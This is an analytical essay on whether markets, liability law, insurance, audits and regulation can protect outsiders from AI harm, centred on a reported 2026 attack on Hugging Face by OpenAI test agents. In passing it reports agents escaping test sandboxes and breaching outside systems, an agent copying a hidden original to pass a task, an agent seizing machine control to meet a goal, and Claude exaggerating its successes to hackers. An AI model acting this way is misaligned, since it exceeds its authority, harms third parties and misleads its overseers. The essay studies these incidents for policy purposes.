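No buyer could have prevented this attack by choosing a different product. A research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased, so customers may have been using the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with safeguards. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack computer systems during this test by a factor of more than 100. With that reduction, a tendency that appeared in one in ten laboratory runs would appear in fewer than one in 1,000.

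This is good for customers, but it also means they learn very little about the laboratory from using the product. A perfectly accurate certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered the danger to Hugging Face. Customers who cared could in principle have avoided OpenAI, but they would have needed to know how carefully it ran its tests, which is even harder to observe than how a chatbot behaves.

Testing is also a normal way to uncover hidden behaviour. OpenAI ran this test to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, and the test harmed an outsider. If customers demand evidence of safety, developers will have to run more such tests, so solving the information problem can create an externality unless somebody also secures the tests.

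Other companies had similar failures. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three breaches in badly configured tests, the earliest from April. Anthropic had found a fourth by 10 September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved one outside testing company. An outside tester may be more independent than the developer, but a mistake in its setup can affect several competing developers at once.

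The developer's knowledge did not always stop the behaviour either. In a complaint filed on 16 November, California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment again on 20 September, after the company had tightened security, and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested the allegation.

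### Does a better agent protect everyone?

A hopeful argument is that if customers insist on agents that stay within their authority, they will also protect outsiders, even without meaning to. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer probably also ignores its owner's instructions, and no company wants an agent like that.

An owner who cares only about himself will sometimes pay for a fix that also protects strangers. Suppose an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions does $15 of expected harm to its owner and another $15 to strangers, and fixing it costs $10. If the owner can see the tendency, he will pay the $10 to avoid his own $15 loss, and the strangers will be protected at no cost to them.

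There is some evidence for this. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software copied the hidden original instead. A customer who paid for new software would feel cheated, whether or not the copying hurt anyone else. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That would have been a fault in the product as well as a danger to outsiders. But OpenAI was also facing investigations and intense publicity, so we can't tell how much of the decision came from concern about customers.

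Several American banks tightened controls on their own AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026). None of the banks had suffered a similar incident, but they reacted because the attack showed that they were at risk too. One anonymous source described a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, although the article gives no purchase figures.

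The banks mostly contained their agents, though, by keeping them away from critical systems, limiting how long they could work and preparing ways to shut them down. If a bank can protect itself for $3 by isolating its own systems, it won't pay $10 for a better-behaved agent, and strangers still face the $15 of expected harm. Some containment does protect strangers, such as restricting which outside systems an agent can reach. The banks are also keeping activity records where agents can't alter them, which could help a victim prove a claim. A small firm without a security department is less likely to do any of this.

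Customers also want qualities that make agents dangerous. A customer with a difficult problem is paying for an agent that won't give up. OpenAI's technical report has a section headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and they could become more likely to join the attack the harder the task was and the longer they worked on it. The 22% of tasks that were unsolved made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another.

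In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took full control of the machine it was working on and used it to change the time. The user would have got what he asked for, and might have been delighted if he never learned how. OpenAI admits that it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training, because people often want clever shortcuts. In the earlier example, if the agent's bad habit also brought its owner $10 of extra business, the habit would cost him only $5 overall, and he would no longer pay $10 to fix it.

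CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could act against a user's original intent, for instance by gaining access to third-party systems. The hopeful argument applies to this case because the user didn't want the model to do that. It applies much less when a user sets an ambitious goal and would rather not know how the agent reached it, as the user in Kolt's example might.

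Keeping an agent within its user's authority gives outsiders no protection when the user wants the harm. The spies who used Claude were authorised to instruct it from their own accounts, so an agent that always stayed within that authority would have served them better. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who wanted to cheat likewise preferred dishonest agents. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its successes to the hackers, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Honest customers would want that fault fixed, but fixing it would help the next group of hackers just as much.

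Buyers' demands therefore protect outsiders best against accidents that also hurt the buyer. An agent's tendency to refuse harmful instructions is a separate quality. An ordinary company may value it a little, because a criminal could steal the company's account and use the agent to harm others, but a buyer who intends misuse will pay for an agent without it.

### Did customers punish OpenAI?

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July 2026, with ten of the quarter's 13 weeks left. Its revenue for that quarter still rose about 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to press reports of an investor presentation summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The number of paying ChatGPT customers rose slightly, to about 100 million. These figures show no collapse in sales like the one that followed the Tylenol poisonings.

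A smaller penalty could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If the attack cost OpenAI 5% of its sales, revenue would have grown by about 58% without it, instead of 50%, and nobody outside the company could tell the difference. OpenAI also released GPT-6 in September, which attracted customers for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

Growth then stopped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales were running at the same annual rate at the end of November as two months earlier, nearly 20% below the company's projections. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, cites the newspaper's sources as saying that customers were disappointed by GPT-6.2, the next model. That is a simpler explanation than a delayed punishment for the incidents, although more incidents had come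 out by then and California sued in November.

The same commentary describes the Journal's chart of spending through OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. Of the money that went to either OpenAI or Anthropic, OpenAI's share was about 20% in January, rose to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, and fell back to the mid-30s. The peak came after the attack became public. Businesses that buy through OpenRouter may be unusually quick to switch, but they are also the customers who could most easily have punished OpenAI. They seem to have chosen models for their quality.

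All these figures need caution. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but it turned out to be about $50 billion. The $70 billion apparently included money that belonged to its partners. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose about 47% to $16.96 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That growth is close to OpenAI's, but the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

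Anthropic wasn't an obviously safer choice, since it disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI did. When every leading developer has had similar incidents, customers can't punish one without rewarding another that did much the same. So the fact that customers stayed with OpenAI doesn't prove they were indifferent to Hugging Face. Testing that would require a rival with a clearly better record and an equally good model.

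Takshashila Institution argues that markets punish a company that discloses an incident, while competitors that stay silent escape. It offers no figures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was still growing by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, well after the company disclosed the espionage, so any punishment was small compared with the demand for better models. The argument could still be right about motives, because managers may keep quiet for fear of a loss that never comes. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and business, although companies list a very wide range of risks in such documents.

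### What the incident records leave out

California's complaint against OpenAI offers unusual evidence that the public record of AI incidents is incomplete. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had told state investigators about more than 80. If so, the public had heard about a third of them at most. Not all the cases were successful attacks, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that OpenAI reported them itself. One alleged case involved non-public data from Australian government websites. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases never became public.

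We know this about OpenAI because a state investigated the company. No similar count exists for most other developers, so a company with few public incidents may be careful or may not have looked. A developer that searches millions of old test records will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't, so it will look worse.

Even the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the information about the May warnings, which matter most for judging what the developer knew, comes from OpenAI's own account.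 METR has since called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to the training that produced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The records are also better for some kinds of harm than for others. Grok's images were public, and developers keep detailed logs of their tests. Nobody keeps a comparable log of bad advice that users followed without finding out it was wrong, so the hidden harm to buyers that worries many writers on AI hardly appears in the records. Attacks by agents working for satisfied customers may also go unrecorded. Counting incidents would therefore overstate the importance of laboratory cases of harm to outsiders relative to harm to customers.

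We also learn little from a count of incidents without knowing how many times nothing went wrong. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, mentions one of the few figures that includes both. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The rate for agents working for paying customers could be far lower, since products have safeguards that tests often remove, but no developer has published it.

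## Which remedies fit which problem

If every developer published how often its agents act without authority, the effect on safety would depend on who read the figure and what they stood to gain or lose. A company choosing an agent could use the figure to protect itself, and an insurer could use it to set a premium. But a fraudster could use it to find an agent that would do whatever he wanted.

The table compares the main remedies that people have proposed for AI.

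| Remedy | How it changes the seller's incentive | Who must observe what | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Buyers pay more for better results | Buyers must see how the model behaves | Harm to outsiders |
| Certification | Buyers pay more for a certified model | A certifier must test the model, and buyers must know which certifiers to trust | Harm to outsiders, and behaviour too rare for tests |
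| Warranties | The seller pays when its product fails | The buyer must notice the failure and trace it to the product | Unnoticed errors, and most harm to outsiders |
| Audits | Somebody with power over the seller acts on the findings | The auditor must see inside the company | Both problems, if nobody acts |
| Liability | The seller pays victims | Victims and courts must find out who caused the harm | Untraceable harm, and harm too large to pay for |
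| Compulsory insurance | A careless seller pays a higher premium | The insurer must tell careful sellers from careless ones | Harm above the policy's limit |
| Standards and licences | The seller risks a fine or a ban | The regulator must know what to require and detect violations | Dangers the regulator hasn't foreseen |

### Test results in the hands of buyers

Evaluations, certificates and warranties mostly work because buyers use them to protect their own interests. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that uncertainty about risk is a major reason large companies hesitate to adopt AI. If so, a developer with a reliable product already has a commercial reason to prove its reliability but lacks a test that customers trust.

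When AI harms strangers, disclosure helps only if buyers already care about those strangers, and they may not care enough to pay for safety. This seems to have limited the effect of Euro NCAP's early pedestrian ratings. Moreira Tomei and colleagues themselves don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

With a warranty, the buyer doesn't need to understand the product, because the seller will pay for its failures. Some AI companies have promised customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, according to Moreira Tomei and colleagues. If the indemnity covers third-party claims, it can protect outsiders too, because the developer ultimately pays when an outsider sues the customer. But if the law gives the outsider no claim, the developer has nothing to indemnify. Other companies leave the risk with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its clients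 bear the losses when an AI agent goes wrong.

Disclosure can also help the wrong buyers. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each choose between two chatbots, one that refuses 95% of requests for help with fraud and one that refuses 60%. If they can't tell the chatbots apart and split evenly, the strict one helps 25 of them and the lax one helps 200, for a total of 225. Once somebody publishes the refusal rates, all 1,000 go to the lax chatbot, which helps 400. Honest customers may switch to the strict chatbot, but that doesn't prevent any fraud, because they weren't going to commit any. Participants in the die-roll experiments behaved much like these fraudsters when they saw the agents' past reports and chose the dishonest agents.

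This argument is stronger for dangers that take expertise to measure than for everyday misuse. A fraudster can try both chatbots in a few minutes without help. An amateur who wants to make a pathogen can't easily judge which model gives correct instructions, but he could find out from a published ranking.

Publication may also shame the lax developer into improving, but in the example its chatbot would have to refuse more than 77.5% of requests before publication reduced fraud overall. A sensible compromise is to tell the public whether a model meets a safety standard and give the details of its weaknesses only to people who can get them fixed.

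### Information for courts, insurers and regulators

Liability and regulation suit harm to outsiders better, but they also need information, which has to reach courts, insurers and regulators rather than customers such as ChatGPT's subscribers. After the attack on Hugging Face, a court would have wanted records showing whose agents broke in and what the company had done to stop them. An insurer would have wanted to know beforehand how often such agents escape from tests. A regulator could have done the most good if it had learned in May that such agents were already getting onto the internet.

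Experts can use information that would mean little to a customer, and they can often keep it confidential. But they usually have to get most of it from the company, and liability might make the company less willing to collect it.

### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan makes this argument in detail in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law lets victims sue for harm.) A company that tests its product for dangers creates a record. If the product later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use that record to show that the product could cause the harm and that the company knew it. The victim may then win punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish serious misconduct.

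The company can use the same record to show that it took care, but it may decide that the record is more likely to hurt than help. Makers of drugs and cars are similarly tempted to avoid testing, but regulators push them to test anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because regulation is weaker and society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a flaw that will do $100 million of harm to outsiders. Checking for the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it costs another $30 million. The developer should check, since it would spend $7 million on average to prevent $20 million of expected harm.

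If the developer doesn't check, there are no test records, and victims win only 30% of the time. The developer expects to pay $6 million in damages, which is less than the $7 million, so it prefers not to check. Its worst choice is to find the flaw and leave it. If the records raise the victims' chance of winning to 90%, it expects to pay $19 million, including the cost of the check but not any punitive damages.

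Supporters of liability have a good reply to part of this. Without liability, a purely selfish developer would have even less reason to check, because it would expect to pay nothing to outsiders. Liability does harm only where a company would have investigated for some other reason, such as curiosity or conscience, but now fears creating records that could be used against it. That harm is real, because AI companies run many tests for such reasons.

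The example also shows how to reduce the developer's reward for staying ignorant of the flaw. If victims could win more than 35% of the time without the developer's records, the developer would check for the flaw and fix it. Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that would help, under which a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless when a model does something outrageous, such as encouraging a user to kill himself.

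Lawsuits also reveal information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The allegation is unproven, but customers would have had little chance of discovering such a thing themselves. Ramakrishnan cites stronger evidence from Conor Dwyer Reynolds, whose research found that private lawsuits played a direct part in starting car recalls.

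### Would strict liability work better?

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold advanced AI developers strictly liable, so that victims needn't prove carelessness. As Ramakrishnan reports his view, a victim suing for negligence has to show which precaution the developer should have taken. If a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution, in which case the victim gets nothing.

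Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. American courts accept that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. But there have been few cases, and the ones he discusses mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users. We don't know how a court would treat a novel kind of attack by an AI agent.

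Weil's other argument is that strict liability avoids a problem with proving causation. Suppose a developer skips a test that would have caught a third of dangerous flaws, and its model then hurts someone. The victim normally has to show that the test would probably have prevented the injury. Since the test misses two flaws out of three, it probably wouldn't have. If courts applied this rule without exception, the developer could skip the test every time and never pay damages. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the model caused the harm.

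Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. For instance, they relax it when a company fails to print a warning, since nobody can prove that the customer would have read it. This is a fair point, but victims would have to rely on judges making an exception. Weil's argument seems stronger for rare behaviour that tests usually miss.

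Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would also make developers somewhat less afraid of their own records, since victims would no longer have to prove what the developer knew. But punitive damages would still depend on that knowledge, and evidence that its model caused the harm would cost the developer even more.

He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the developer's logs could identify the model. So any kind of liability gives the developer some reason to allow downloads, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, at least, a jury could count that choice against the developer.

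Legislators could directly punish developers for staying ignorant of dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who harm someone could pay extra damages if they had failed to look for the danger or to hire competent independent investigators. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if they hadn't hired such investigators. He doubts that these rules would be enough, and concludes that independent experts or officials need legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

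This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### Harm that the developer can't pay for

Ramakrishnan also considers a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The costs and risks in the table below are his, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

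| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society. But under strict liability, the developer picks the basic one, because it can lose only its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because taking more care improves a developer's chance of persuading a jury that it did enough.

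His numbers only partly support his argument. If a jury would always blame a developer with the basic programme, the advanced programme is worth buying as long as it gives the developer more than a 60% chance of escaping liability. But even a guarantee of escaping liability wouldn't make the comprehensive programme worth $200 million to a developer that has an alternative costing $60 million. No rule that threatens only the company's assets would achieve the best outcome here, but a regulator with the power to require the comprehensive programme would.

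A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may also become more reckless. It has little left to lose before the case comes to court, and a risky new model may be its only chance of survival. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, even if the developer wasn't malicious or reckless, because the damages from a catastrophe itself couldn't be collected afterwards. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but the developer could pay almost none of the $1 trillion if it happened. If the developer owes $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, its expected punitive damages are also $100 million, which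 gives it a reason to reduce the risk.

This is a clever way to deal with judgment-proof companies, but a court would need a lot of information to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Some disasters might also come without a smaller accident first. Ramakrishnan's concern about concealment also becomes more serious, because a developer that could have admitted to a $10 million accident now has more than $1 billion to gain from hiding it.

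### Insurance and risk bonds

A developer that can lose only $5 billion has no selfish reason to insure against a $200 billion disaster, so the law would have to require it to. If an insurer could tell the safety programmes apart, full cover would cost about $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The developer would choose the comprehensive programme to save on premiums.

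It wouldn't even need full cover. In this example, the developer would make the right choice as long as its assets and insurance together exceeded $37.5 billion, less than a fifth of the possible damage. (Victims would still go without most of their compensation.)

Compulsory insurance would make things worse if the insurer couldn't tell the programmes apart. A fully insured developer would pay the same premium whatever it did, so it would save the $10 million and run no safety programme. With insurance, the problem of harm to outsiders becomes one of whether insurers can judge how safe a developer is, and insurers at least have money at stake and can hire experts.

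Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters responded to higher property insurance premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. But an AI model's disposition is harder for an insurer to inspect than a roof, and many companies may rely on the same model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If one shared flaw makes them all fail at once, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It may charge far more for that risk or refuse to cover it.

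American nuclear power is a partial precedent. Each reactor operator must buy around $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care how safe the others are. A similar pool of AI developers would have far fewer members, and a single disaster might put them all in financial trouble.

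Another proposal is for developers to sell *AI risk bonds*. Investors would put money into a protected account and receive interest. Victims would get the money if the developer's AI caused a disaster of a kind defined in advance; otherwise, investors would get it back. On a $10 billion bond, investors who expected a 1% chance of a payout each year would want at least $100 million a year in extra interest. A developer that convinced them the chance was 0.1% would save $90 million a year.

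Unlike an insurer's promise, the money would be there even if everyone involved went bankrupt. The weak point is the definition of a disaster. Under the proposal, developers would write their own, on the assumption that investors would demand higher interest if a definition were too narrow. But a narrow definition is good for investors, because it makes them less likely to lose their money, so somebody who represents the victims would have to write it. A developer that can't pay for a disaster also has little reason to issue such a bond unless the law requires it.

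Neither insurance nor bonds could cover a $100 trillion catastrophe. Payments made after harm on that scale would do almost nothing to deter developers or compensate victims, so governments have to rely mainly on rules that apply beforehand. Examples are the compulsory trials that Guerreiro and colleagues studied and a licence that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model. These rules don't depend on anyone being able to pay for the disaster, but they work only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model in time.

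### Can a bystander claim in Europe?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give some victims of AI a clearer right to compensation. It updates the EU's product liability rules to cover software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Article 5 gives a right to compensation to any natural person harmed by a defective product, so a bystander can claim on the same terms as a buyer, and courts don't have to decide whether a buyer's spouse or child counts as an outsider.

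Victims don't have to show that the maker was careless, and the maker can't contract out of its liability to them. That liability doesn't shrink when a third party contributed to the harm, so a developer may have to compensate the victim in full if a criminal exploits a defective safeguard. This is close to the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier recommend when users can't pay, except that the victim doesn't have to pursue the user first. But the victim must still show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a model that resists most attempts at misuse may meet that expectation.

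The Directive also helps courts get some of the information they need. A judge can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and will presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. When a case is too complex for the victim to prove, the judge can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely. Makers can try to rebut these presumptions.

A maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defence doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, so a developer gains less by choosing not to look for defects. But if no existing test could have revealed a rare disposition, the victim bears the loss.

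The Directive leaves out much of the harm in the recent incidents. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for their work. Companies can't claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. A woman whose picture Grok altered could claim only if she had suffered medically recognised psychological harm. ActuIA points out that someone who loses only money because of an AI agent isn't covered either. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably protect a laboratory testing an unreleased model. Victims keep any other rights they have under national law.

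The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Countries may set up compensation schemes for cases where the maker is insolvent, but they don't have to.

Governments have been slow to put the Directive into national law. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The start date hadn't changed by mid-November, when The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reported that Britain's Law Commission was consulting on similar rules.

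A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence laws. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and lawmakers now disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The new product rules already cover harm from defective products, so the case for another law is stronger for the harm they leave out, including harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies testing harm as part of the renewed debate.

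### Laws that inform regulators

The other main laws work through officials instead of victims.

| Measure | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | State attorney general |
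| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

The EU AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them, which helps those companies judge what they are buying. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society, secure the models and report serious incidents to regulators. These duties mainly address harm to outsiders. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if no disaster has occurred. Victims don't receive the fines, but if a developer broke a mandatory safety rule, that can help them prove a defect under the product liability rules.

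A code of practice explains how developers can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says they must decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking each serious risk, and give those people enough staff, money and information. This might have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs it saw in May 2026. The report bases its advice on legal analysis and good practice in other dangerous industries, so it explains the code's purpose but doesn't show that the code prevents accidents.

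New York and Illinois passed their laws after California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by the three laws. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. In Illinois, they must report within 72 hours to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Customers can't judge those risks by using the product, so it makes sense to send the information to the state.

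These laws target enormous disasters. An earlier version of the Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. California's definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The attack on Hugging Face was that kind of attack, but it apparently caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Sexual images and bad medical advice usually fall even further outside the definition.

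The Illinois penalties are small for the companies covered by the state's audit rule. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The audit rule covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue. A developer that would have to spend $30 million to comply might prefer to pay the fine, unless it feared the publicity. Victims can't sue under the Illinois law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

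Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from relying on developers' own documents to verification. The audit checks compliance, so it can show that a developer followed the required procedures without showing that its models are safe. The first audits are more than a year away.

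There is good evidence from another industry that the way auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit on smoke and dust when 59% actually did. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Since pollution mainly harms outsiders, this suggests that honest audits can reduce an externality when a regulator backs them. In Illinois, the AI developer hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat before the experiment.

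AB 1405, a Californian bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This would make it easier to tell good auditors from bad ones, but it wouldn't make a developer act on the auditors' findings. SB 813, another Californian bill from that year, originally proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and that certification help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. That would give a developer a reason to seek certification even if its customers didn't care about harm to outsiders. But it would also encourage the developer to find the most lenient certifier, and victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

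Companies commit to less under the White House accord. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump they would maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and set up a board committee. These steps could help a well-meaning company notice warnings like the ones at OpenAI. They don't make any company pay for harm to outsiders, and no court can enforce the promises. A company that broke them would mainly risk bad publicity, and only if somebody outside the company found out.
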